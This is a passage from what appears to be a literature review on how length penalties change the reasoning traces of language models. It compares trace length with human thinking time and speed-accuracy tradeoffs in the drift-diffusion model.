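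The best evidence of something like giving up comes from *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to prefer its shorter answers whether or not they were correct. Most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, while correct ones shrank by 10–25%. But wrong answers can shrink even when training doesn't penalize their length. Under the cutoff in *DLER*, the average wrong trace on the AIME fell from 736 steps to 131, and the average correct one from 245 to 108. The wrong traces probably shrank more because they had been so far over the limit.

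### Which problems lose accuracy

The drift-diffusion model predicts that shorter thinking reduces accuracy the most on problems of medium difficulty. He et al. first looked for this pattern without training a model. They sampled many answers to each question from three Qwen3 models and compared short answers with long ones. Accuracy stayed high at almost any length on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, and it stayed low on questions the model solved at most 25% of the time. Length mattered mainly on the questions in between, where answers much shorter or much longer than the typical correct one were less accurate.

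This supports the prediction about where length matters, but less thinking does not always reduce accuracy there. After He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a plain length penalty, its accuracy improved on a notable fraction of the medium questions. They explain that in long answers the model often overrides a correct line of reasoning. Chance may account for some of the improvement, because they grouped questions by the original model's accuracy, and a model that does badly on a question by luck tends to do better when tested again.

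In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) divided MATH problems into two groups at a success rate of 75%. Under a uniform length penalty, accuracy held steady on problems above that rate but fell sharply on those below it. The lower group mixes medium problems with nearly impossible ones, so the result is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it closely.

Lee and colleagues, whose self-adjusting penalty applies only to correct answers, give a finer breakdown. MATH grades its problems by difficulty, from level 1 to 5.

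| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2,814 | 603 | 79% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 3,266 | 845 | 74% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | 4,374 | 1,580 | 64% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 6,062 | 2,071 | 66% |
| 5 | 78.4% | 74.6% | 8,404 | 3,986 | 53% |

Accuracy fell only on level 5, by five of its 134 problems. The model already solved 78% of that level, so even the top level was far from hopeless for it. These figures are consistent with a loss that grows from easy to medium problems, but they can't show whether the loss shrinks again on problems that are much harder for the model.

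A model that already writes far more than it needs to can lose many tokens before it loses accuracy. Su and colleagues drew ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and found that the shortest answer was correct for over 60% of questions. They conclude that models overthink easy problems and sometimes underthink hard ones.

The evidence for underthinking is weaker. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH problems that neither model ever solved, but 5,240 on those that it never solved and the other model sometimes did. It apparently stopped earlier on problems within reach of a similar model. The other model did the reverse, averaging 7,387 tokens on problems that only it failed and 6,500 on those that both failed. An 8,000-token cap also cut off the longest answers. Overall, both models still wrote the most on problems they never solved, as people do when they use one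 threshold for everything.

### Minimum lengths and a common frontier

As Hou and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, to produce shorter traces, its average AIME trace fell from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with accuracy close to the original. Below a critical length, accuracy dropped sharply. The drift-diffusion model doesn't predict a sudden drop, because its error rate changes smoothly with the threshold. But one can occur in mathematics problems, since a calculation that needs ten steps may yield nothing after seven.

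But length may not be the only cause of the drop. QwQ-32B did worse with a 4,000-token limit than with a 3,000-token one, which suggests that the training itself was going badly. Aggarwal and Welleck found no sudden drop when they asked for between 512 and 3,600 tokens. Each doubling of length raised accuracy by about the same amount. Both results could be true if each problem has its own minimum length, because averaging over problems with different minimums produces a smooth curve.

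Accuracy can also fall when traces get too long. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models under penalties of varying strength and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% when trained with a penalty, using about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when trained without one, using more than 12,000. With the longer traces, the model's most frequent answer was right on more problems, but its individual attempts differed from that answer more often. In the drift-diffusion model, extra evidence never increases this kind of variation.

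The training method may matter more than the penalty formula. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier cutoffs lost accuracy because of faults in the training. At the start of their own runs, every attempt at nearly half the problems scored zero, mostly because the attempts ran past the limit, so the model learned mainly from problems that were already easy. They made three changes:

- They measured the spread of scores over a whole batch of problems instead of within each one.
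- They let rare words such as "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning, gain more probability in a single update.
- They discarded problems on which every attempt scored zero or every attempt succeeded.

With these changes, their 7-billion-parameter model cut its average length by 69% and improved slightly on all five mathematics benchmarks. They then replaced the cutoff with L1-Max and two other penalties. No penalty was better overall. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length along roughly the same frontier, the best accuracy available at each length.

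If this holds generally, models differ from people, for whom instructions and deadlines produce different speed-accuracy curves. But the comparison leaves out the plain length penalty. Cutoffs and L1-Max both give wrong answers a reward of zero, and discarding problems the model fails on every attempt removes the cases where the reward formulas differ most.

A stronger penalty can still give a model a worse tradeoff between accuracy and length. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tested coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 and found that higher ones reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Early in training, shorter attempts were more often correct, so the model could cut some text without losing accuracy. That link weakened as training continued, but the penalty stayed the same.

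### Penalties that adjust to difficulty

Many recent designs reduce the length penalty on hard problems. Feng and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is the share of attempts that succeed. The multiplier is 1 when every attempt succeeds, 0.29 when half do and 0 when none do. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 56% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. Nohara and colleagues tested a formula that multiplies the penalty by the success rate itself but never lets it fall to zero. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies no penalty until accuracy passes a set level, then increases the penalty as accuracy improves.

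The best policy in the drift-diffusion model does the opposite, spending the least time on hopeless problems. The difference makes sense during training, because a problem that the AI model fails today may become solvable if it keeps trying. Longer deliberation was similarly worthwhile in the simulations where it improved a solver's skill. After training, continuing to try may only waste tokens.

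Extra length doesn't always help on hard problems either. He and colleagues found that it made little difference on questions their models almost never solved, so they based the length reward on each problem's attempts. Training rewards length on a problem if the longer half of the attempts is more accurate, and penalises it if the shorter half is. With this method, Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens than the original model.

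Developers' reports show some of these designs in use:

- *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with L1's exact target, followed by about 100 with its maximum. The prompts stated budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.
- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a charge that applies only near the maximum length. It relaxes for correct answers to hard problems, but wrong answers pay at a fixed rate.
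- *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding model, describes a number of free tokens, after which successful attempts lose reward with the logarithm of their length. Failed attempts pay nothing extra for length, so as not to discourage exploration.

*Think Twice* (2026), the report on a model called Metis-1.6, describes a problem with penalizing long correct answers. The model's training reward gave a correct attempt 1 point if it was no longer than the median correct attempt and 0.5 if it was longer. If a share p of the attempts is correct, and half of the correct ones are short, the average score is 0.75p. Once p exceeds two-thirds, that average is above 0.5, so training makes every longer correct solution less likely. The remedy was to stop counting correct attempts as below average, so that training still favors short correct attempts but no longer discourages long ones.

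None of these four reports covers a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are weak evidence about the length pressure on the strongest systems.

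## Whether reasoning tokens behave like human thinking time

The drift-diffusion predictions apply to reasoning models only if tokens can stand in for human thinking time. This requires a model to write more on problems that take people longer and to stop when it has enough evidence for an answer. Researchers have good evidence for the first condition but much weaker evidence for the second.

### Problems that take people longer

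De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timing the people and counting the tokens in the models' traces. They didn't time the models because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem takes, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

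The seven tasks were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements and ARC. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

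*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the results for the main model, DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only seven tasks, and they differed so much in how much work they took that almost any measure of effort would put an arithmetic problem below an ARC puzzle. The 0.57 is better evidence because problems within a task are much more alike.

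Long questions can also inflate the match between human response times and trace length, because they take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) controlled for question length in a test of choosing the best explanation. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. After the control, the correlation between 120 people's response times and trace length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models.

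People and models also found the same items hard. People got 82.5% right on the items that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it missed. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, also correlated with human times at 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. The difference between this correlation and DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could be due to chance, so the match may not come from training models to reason.

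Individual traces are noisy, as individual response times are. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. (The averaged runs also used a different sampling setting.)

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that models may simply copy the lengths of the worked solutions they learn from, which are longer for harder problems. This could explain why reasoning token counts match human thinking time.

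The best evidence against this comes from a task with no right answers. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. If only one post contains a serious slur, the slur usually decides the answer. If both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh the topic, the replies and other details. People took 31% longer on same-slur pairs, and six reasoning models wrote 51% to 306% more.

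Davidson set the difficulty in advance, and the posts were similar in length, so copied solution lengths are a less likely explanation. Davidson acknowledges that models may still have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons. For single decisions, the correlation between trace length and the time people took was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged all decisions about the same pairing of slurs. Trace length therefore predicts which kinds of case people find hard much better than it predicts how long one person will take over one case.

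Trace length can also predict human mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people were less accurate on the everyday reasoning questions for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning traces. The length of these traces predicted people's accuracy better than another model's confidence in its answers did.

Reasoning token counts do not always match human thinking time. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more when squaring a number than when adding numbers and then squaring the sum, even though the second task includes the first. Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers. However, they compared only 12 problems. Hu and Wang tested arithmetic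 more broadly, varying features such as the number of digits and whether the problem required carrying. The harder version got longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons, but some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

### What the effort setting changes

Changing the reasoning effort of the two GPT-OSS models barely affected how closely their token counts tracked human thinking times. Hu and Wang tested both models at low, medium and high effort on all the tasks except ARC. The correlation with human times across tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high, and the correlations within tasks also barely changed. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its tokens among problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total.

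However, the setting barely changed trace length. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang point out that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting did not change trace length, but they treat the lack of change as evidence for a cap. That reading is plausible, since a cap that traces seldom reach has little effect. But their statistical tests could not distinguish no change in the match from a small one, and both models come from the same family.

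A stable match would also be weak evidence if the traces had become much shorter. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of token counts and response times, and cutting every trace by the same percentage leaves that correlation unchanged. Lowering a threshold has nearly the same effect. In the earlier example of a solver that halves its threshold on every problem, the logarithms of the old and new decision times have a correlation of 0.996. So a solver could lower its threshold a lot and still match human times about as well as before. The only evidence against a lower threshold in these two models is that they didn't write much less.

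The effort setting on these models is therefore a poor equivalent of the word "Fast!" on a screen. Similarly, when Vankov and colleagues varied the effort of GPT-OSS-120B and, in one condition, removed the trace, accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. Arthur found that more effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of the explanation problems, so some of these tasks were probably too easy to show a benefit.

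Other models, such as L1, follow length requests much more closely. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that a requested budget controls actual token use less directly than it appears to. An experiment on length pressure should therefore measure the tokens a model writes rather than rely on the requested budget.

A length penalty could still lower a threshold. The penalty acts during training, which is when Hu and Wang think a model learns how to allocate its tokens. The lower threshold would then be one of the lasting habits that distinguish a penalised model from a hurried person.

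Training can also damage how a model allocates tokens across problems. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the traces of reasoning models. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. A length penalty works differently from imitation, so it may not do the same damage. Researchers could check by measuring the correlation before and after training with a penalty. If the penalty only lowers a shared threshold, the correlation should barely change. If the model learns to give up on the hardest problems, the correlation should fall, because those problems take people longest.

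### Whether a trace accumulates evidence

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested seven language models on a text version of the task that the drift-diffusion model describes. Each language model sees one letter per turn and decides at the end which of two letters appeared more often. The best method is to keep a running difference, adding one for each A and subtracting one for each B. This difference is the total x from the drift-diffusion model, without the noise.

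Xue and colleagues estimated how much the letter at each position influenced the final choice. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and under most conditions the models did no better than guessing. When they reasoned first, every position had nearly equal influence. In the traces the researchers inspected, the models did this by going back through the letters and counting them in writing. All the evidence had arrived before the trace began, so the trace was closer to a recount than to a running total of incoming evidence.

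The models wrote much more when there were more letters, but only a little less when one letter had a larger lead. In the drift-diffusion model, a larger lead means a higher drift rate and should shorten the decision considerably. In this task, however, a larger lead saves little for a solver who wants to be certain. With 40 letters split 22 to 18, that solver has to find 21 of the leading letter, which happens at about the 38th letter on average. With a 24 to 16 split, it happens at about the 35th. A threshold solver accepts some risk of error and could stop much earlier, but the small saving in tokens suggests that the models rarely did.

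Practice didn't teach the models to keep a running count either. Over ten games with feedback, their direct answers got worse while their confidence rose. But ten games in one conversation is very little practice compared with the two weeks of daily sessions in which people learned to set their thresholds.

Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposes an alternative in which a trace is a search for clues. Each clue makes others easier to find. If m is the share of the clues found so far, and t is the position in the trace, then

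dm/dt = (1 − m) · [ε + β · G(m)]

Here ε is the rate of finding clues by accident, β is how much known clues help, and G(m) grows as the model finds more clues. Ai tested the equation on traces from a strong model, treating a token as a clue if a weaker model found it unexpectedly hard to predict. The equation fitted only the first half of the average trace, and only after Ai adjusted several settings, so this is modest support.

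A solver with half the clues to a mathematics problem may have no answer at all, whereas one with half the evidence for a two-choice problem still has a better than even chance of being right. This would fit the idea that each problem has its own minimum length of reasoning.

#### Continuing after the answer

A solver with an evidence threshold should stop once it has enough evidence for its answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, located the first step at which the correct answer appeared in traces from three models on 500 MATH problems. Over half of the samples continued for a substantial number of steps after that point. In one example, the model reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

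The models could still have a threshold. Huang and colleagues could identify the first correct step because they had the answer key. A model that has written an answer may still have little evidence that it is correct, and a solver with a high threshold would keep checking.

Another experiment in the same work suggests that much of the extra text is unnecessary. On 100 MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with ordinary sampling, averaging 3,419 tokens per response. Huang and colleagues then explored several continuations at once and kept the ones the model gave the highest average probability. Accuracy rose to 92%, and the average response fell to 2,609 tokens. They conclude that models can implicitly identify when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. However, the search also chooses between lines of reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from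 better solutions rather than better stopping.

If much of the text after the first correct answer is unnecessary, a length penalty can remove it without reducing the evidence behind the answer. That would help explain why several penalties cut token use on MATH by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy.

#### Attempts that fail

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues and found a difference that the correlations don't show. On the same ARC puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models produced longer traces when they failed. The intuitive judgements showed a similar pattern. In relational reasoning, separate analyses of people and models found that successful attempts were longer for both, although each model made only five to eight errors.

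Some people seem to have given up early on ARC puzzles. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. In the moving-dots experiments, by contrast, people spent too long on displays they couldn't judge. Persisting may have seemed less worthwhile on ARC because a puzzle takes much more work than looking at dots.

The AI models' long failures fit Ratcliff's version of the drift-diffusion model, in which errors are slow, better than the people's short failures do. A single threshold would also produce long failures, and they suggest that these models weren't giving up early on puzzles they were unlikely to solve. But Wang had only one attempt per puzzle from each model, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. If the weaker models also wrote more, the same pattern could appear even if no single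 model wrote more when it failed.

### Longer traces and abler models

Educational testers have methods for estimating a student's ability and speed together, from the answers and the time each one took. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted one of these to language models by replacing time with trace length. For each model and question,

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a·θ + b)

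log(trace length) = ω − φ·τ + noise

The model's ability is θ and its speed is τ. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. For each question, b is how easy it is, ω is how much writing it typically takes, and a and φ are how strongly the result depends on ability and speed, respectively. If φ is 0.5, a model that is one unit slower writes about 65% more. The method also estimates ρ, the correlation between ability and speed across all the models.

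Xu and colleagues fitted the equations to 138 combinations of model and prompt on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Ability and speed had a strong negative correlation on every set, meaning that more capable models tended to write longer traces. The correlation was stronger on the harder sets.

The correlation is across different models, and training that makes a model better at mathematics often also makes it write more. A speed-accuracy tradeoff requires ability to stay the same, so this correlation isn't one, and it doesn't follow that a given model would improve by writing more. The earlier finding that slower people are more often right has the same limitation, because it comes from comparing different people.

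Trace length helped predict how models would answer new questions. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.18 when trace length was included, compared with 0.27 for a method that used accuracy alone. But a method that treats long traces as a sign of ability could underrate a model trained to be brief. On the 2025 AIME, Xu and colleagues' method ranked a Qwen model that got 14 problems right above another that got 15 right, because the lower-scoring model's traces were longer (5,922 tokens on average, compared with 5,168).

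If a length penalty halved a model's traces without changing its accuracy, this method would tend to lower the model's estimated ability. The drift-diffusion model implies higher ability, since reaching the same accuracy in less time requires a higher drift rate. A correlation estimated from models under no pressure to be brief is therefore a poor basis for judging models under that pressure.

### Computation outside the trace

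The most serious objection to counting tokens is that the real computation takes place inside the network. Wenshuo Wang argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) that a model reasons mainly through its hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing each token, and that the written trace shows only part of them. Researchers can sometimes predict from these states whether an answer will be right before the model has written out its reasoning. They can also improve a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for any written steps. If Wang is right, trace length might measure how wordy a model is rather than how much it thinks.

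De Varda and colleagues accept part of this. MIT News reports their view that the computation probably doesn't happen in language, because traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. They reply that even if a trace describes the reasoning poorly, its length can still track how much work the problem required. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so the token count indicates how much sequential computation the model did, whatever the words were. In support of this reply, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a written chain of thought on some tasks. Human response times are limited in a similar way, because they include time spent reading and moving a finger and don't show what the person was thinking.

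This reply works well enough for comparing which problems take more computation, but less so for a model under a length penalty. Token counts measure computation reasonably well as long as a model does about the same amount of useful work per token. A length penalty can change that amount, since it rewards a model for doing the same work in fewer written steps. The size of the change depends on how much the model can work out without writing.

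Wenshuo Wang also describes cases where the computation does happen in the written steps, such as when the answer has to come from running a program or from a series of tool calls. The letter-counting task seems to be another, since the models did badly at it until they could write the counts down. On tasks like these, a model can't save many tokens by doing the computation in its hidden states instead, so the human findings about time pressure are most likely to apply.

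## Whether pressure makes reasoning stop sooner or makes it worse

Writing fewer tokens can lower a model's accuracy in two ways. The model may reason as well as before but stop earlier, or it may make less progress with each step. In the drift-diffusion model, stopping earlier corresponds to a lower threshold, and making less progress per step corresponds to a lower drift rate. The table shows how each change affects a solver whose drift rate and threshold both start at 1.

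| Change | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Threshold halved | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| Drift rate halved | 26.9% | 0.92 |
| Both halved | 37.8% | 0.24 |

The error rate depends only on the product of the threshold and the drift rate, so halving either one reduces accuracy by the same amount. But lowering the threshold shortens decisions while lowering the drift rate lengthens them, so a drop in drift rate can't explain why hurried people answer faster. Whether their drift rate falls along with their threshold is an open question. If it does, they lose accuracy from both changes. The solver in the last row makes 11 more errors per hundred decisions than the one with only a lower threshold, and is no faster.

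The textbook answer is that pressure changes only the threshold. This rests on an assumption psychologists call selective influence, which Smith and Lilburn (2020) describe in *Vision for the blind*. Under this assumption, an experimental change should affect only the parameter that theory links it to. Speed instructions should affect the threshold, the clarity of the dots should affect the drift rate, and payoffs that favour one answer should affect the starting point.

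### What speed instructions change in people

A lower threshold shortens response times and a lower drift rate lengthens them, so researchers can estimate both from the accuracy and timing of a person's answers. In *The Hare and the Tortoise*, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) did this for people judging brightness and found that instructions to answer quickly lowered both. They got this result with two leading models of decision-making and with a test that relied on neither. Using the models, they also found it in two other tasks, deciding whether a string of letters is a word and recognising studied items from memory.

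Smith and Lilburn list five other groups with similar findings, including Starns and colleagues, and call these findings the most challenging violations of selective influence. One of the groups, Vandekerckhove and colleagues, reanalysed an experiment that others had explained by the threshold alone and found that changes in both parameters described it better.

Practice may remove the effect of speed pressure on drift rate. In Zhang and Rowe (2014), *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, six people judged moving dots on six days, making 672 decisions a day. They were told to be fast in half the blocks and accurate in the other half. The threshold was lower in the fast blocks on every day, but the drift rate was reliably lower only on the first. Zhang and Rowe connect this to a finding by Rae and colleagues that speed instructions lower the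 drift rate more on harder tasks, since a task is hardest when it is new. However, the sample was very small, and the change in the effect between the first and fifth days narrowly missed statistical significance.

Other experiments found no effect on drift rate at all:

- Herz, Bange and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, tested 13 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy people. Speed instructions lowered the threshold in both groups and left the drift rate unchanged. Accuracy didn't reliably change either, so the experiment had little chance of detecting worse evidence.
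- In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the 32 people who lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy under speed instructions had lowered their thresholds from 1.63 to 1.29, with no detectable change in drift rate.
- *Are you confident enough to act?* compared eight versions of the model, and the best one had a separate threshold for each instruction but a single drift rate.
- *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* gives the firmest negative result. Its data were about 14 times more probable if instructions had no effect on drift rate than if they had one.

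*Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* found the opposite effect, with a higher estimated drift rate under speed instructions (0.08) than under accuracy instructions (0.05). Rae and colleagues had found that drift rate decreased under speed instructions, also in recognition memory, so differences between tasks can't fully explain the conflicting results.

### Why a lower drift rate may not mean worse thinking

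Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers estimate the drift rate. Smith and Lilburn describe a blind test in which 17 teams analysed data from a moving-dots task. The organisers had varied the instructions, the difficulty of the task and how often each direction appeared. Each team received 14 data sets, each with two conditions, and had to work out from the answers and response times how the two conditions differed. The teams usually identified the right change, but tended to read a change in speed instructions as a change in both caution and difficulty.

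Rae and colleagues found the same pattern, but the test can't show whether it is real, because the organisers knew which instructions they had given but not how those instructions affected people's thinking. Many teams also wrongly reported a change in non-decision time. In *Speed–accuracy manipulations and diffusion modeling*, Lerche and Voss ask whether speed instructions really shorten non-decision time or whether the estimates are at fault.

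Smith and Lilburn blame the assumption that evidence arrives at a constant average rate from the start. People form a full impression of a spot of light in under 100 milliseconds, but need around 450 milliseconds for moving dots. Early evidence about the dots may therefore be weaker than later evidence. Smith and Lilburn reanalysed the data from the blind test and found that a model in which the evidence grows stronger over time fitted better overall.

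Suppose a person gains 1 unit of evidence per 100 milliseconds for the first 400 milliseconds and 3 units per 100 milliseconds after that. Someone who answers after 500 milliseconds has gained 7 units, an average of 1.4 per 100 milliseconds. Someone who answers after 900 milliseconds has gained 19, an average of 2.1. A model that assumes a constant drift rate would estimate a lower rate for the faster person, although both gained evidence at the same rate until the faster one answered. According to Zhang and Rowe, Rae and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their results.

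Researchers can easily make the same mistake with reasoning models. If a trace begins by restating the problem, its first few hundred tokens bring the model little closer to an answer. A shorter trace then gains less accuracy per token, even if its reasoning is no worse. To find out whether pressure makes reasoning worse, researchers have to compare hurried and unhurried reasoning at the same point in the trace.

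### Errors at every step

A harder problem for the comparison is that reasoning usually takes several steps. The drift-diffusion model and its relatives describe a single uninterrupted build-up of evidence that ends in one response, so a chain of inferences needs a different model. Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, warn that applying these models to other kinds of task can produce misleading results. Slowness alone may not be an obstacle. *Experimental validation of the diffusion model* tested speed instructions on decisions that took several seconds, well beyond the usual recommended limit of 1.5 seconds, and the results resembled earlier ones.

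Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, studied such a chain by showing people a machine with five coloured lights in a row. Each pair of neighbouring lights either always matched or always differed. People learned these rules from neighbouring pairs, in blocks of 16 questions, until they got at least 15 right in two consecutive blocks. They then answered 40 questions that covered every pair of lights, such as whether the fifth light is on when the first is off. A diagram of the connections stayed on the screen, but it didn't show which neighbours matched.

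In the test, 81 people had no time limit, and another 81 had five seconds per question. A late answer counted as wrong. The limit reduced the median response time from 3.52 to 2.46 seconds.

Each light was equally likely to be on or off, so people couldn't fall back on a rule of thumb. Prystawski and Goodman expected hurried people to do nearly as well as others on neighbouring lights, which they had practised, and to drop to chance on distant ones because they would have no time to reason. Instead, accuracy fell at every distance, including a single step, but stayed above chance on the longer chains. For lights two or more steps apart, the odds of a correct answer were about 4.4 times higher without the time limit, and the effect of the limit didn't reliably depend on distance.

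Their explanation is that hurried people still go through every step but make more mistakes at each one. Let p be the chance of an error at one step and n the number of steps. Because a light can only be on or off, a second error cancels the first, so the final answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. Each further step multiplies the reasoner's advantage over guessing by 1 − 2p, which gives

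P(correct) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

With p = 0.1 and four steps, (1 − 0.2)^4 is 0.41, so accuracy is about 70%. Raising p to 0.2 lowers that value to 0.13 and accuracy to about 56%. The last row of the table shows roughly what Prystawski and Goodman originally expected from hurried people.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error per step | 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
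| 20% error per step | 80% | 68% | 61% | 56% |
| No reasoning beyond one step | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The experiment also found that time pressure hurt neighbouring pairs slightly more than distant ones when measured in odds, the opposite of the original prediction. The formula predicts this too. When p doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.25 at one step and only 1.84 at four.

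Oddly, people who could take four hasty steps in five seconds didn't use that time to take one step carefully. Prystawski and Goodman suggest that people accept a fixed error rate per step because deciding how careful to be on each question may take too much effort. This resembles the single threshold that people seem to use in dot tasks, whatever the difficulty.

Prystawski and Goodman acknowledge that people reasoning carefully but running out of time might also explain the results. The drop at one step counts against this, since people in both groups typically took about three seconds or less per pair by the end of training. But the scoring may have caused some of that drop, because answers given after five seconds counted as wrong even if the reasoning was good.

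#### A language model with less computation per step

To show how noisier steps might arise, Prystawski and Goodman trained small language models on the same task. Each was an eight-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained each model only on neighbouring pairs, until the average probability it gave the right answers was above 90%. To answer a question about distant lights, the model predicted each light along the path in turn.

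The researchers then took the predictions from layer 2, 4 or 6 instead of the last layer. The model still went through every step but did less computation on each. Accuracy generally fell at every distance as they used earlier layers. The results from layer 6 resembled those of the unhurried people, and the results from layer 4 resembled those of the hurried people. The match holds only on average, and for some arrangements of the lights, layer 6 did as well as layer 8 or better.

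A length penalty doesn't reduce computation in this way, because every token still passes through all the layers. It could still have a similar effect if the model spends fewer tokens on each step or drops the checks that catch its mistakes. The damage would usually be worse than with the lights, because two errors in a calculation rarely cancel. If a solution needs 50 correct steps, raising the error rate per step from 1% to 2% lowers the chance of getting all of them right from 61% to 36%.

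If length pressure makes each step less reliable, accuracy should fall on problems with many steps even when the model finishes its solution. If pressure only makes the model stop sooner, most of the losses should come from traces that end before the work is complete. Accuracy on hard problems alone can't distinguish these explanations. For example, under a self-adjusting penalty, accuracy dropped only on the hardest level of MATH. That result fits both explanations, because hard problems tend to have more steps and also more work to leave undone.

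### Stopping people and models at the same point

Psychologists can compare hurried and unhurried thinking after the same amount of time by controlling when people answer. In the response-signal method, a tone or light tells people to answer immediately, at a time that varies from trial to trial. Averaging over many trials gives a curve of accuracy against time. Because people can't choose when to stop, their thresholds have much less influence on the curve. If speed instructions change only the threshold, hurried and unhurried people should be about equally accurate at any given signal time. If the instructions make the evidence worse, the hurried people's curve should be lower.

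*Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* used the method to measure how the drift rate changes during a decision, instead of inferring it from the data the model had to explain. In the main experiment, speed instructions reduced accuracy from 98% to 90% and average response time from 593 to 498 milliseconds. In the model, people can also trade speed for accuracy by waiting before they start to gather evidence, which can help when the earliest evidence is misleading.

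Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, applied the same idea to language models. They let a model reason normally, cut the stored trace after a set number of tokens and added text that closed the reasoning. They then recorded the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% with its complete traces. Accuracy rose steeply and then flattened, much as it does in human curves.

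The content of the trace matters as well as its length. Replacing the trace with equally long reasoning about another question lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

#### Lower effort mostly means finishing earlier

Carlon and colleagues compared low and medium effort with high effort in GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, using MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. When they cut the high-effort trace to the length of the lower-effort one, lower effort was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate across the eight comparisons.

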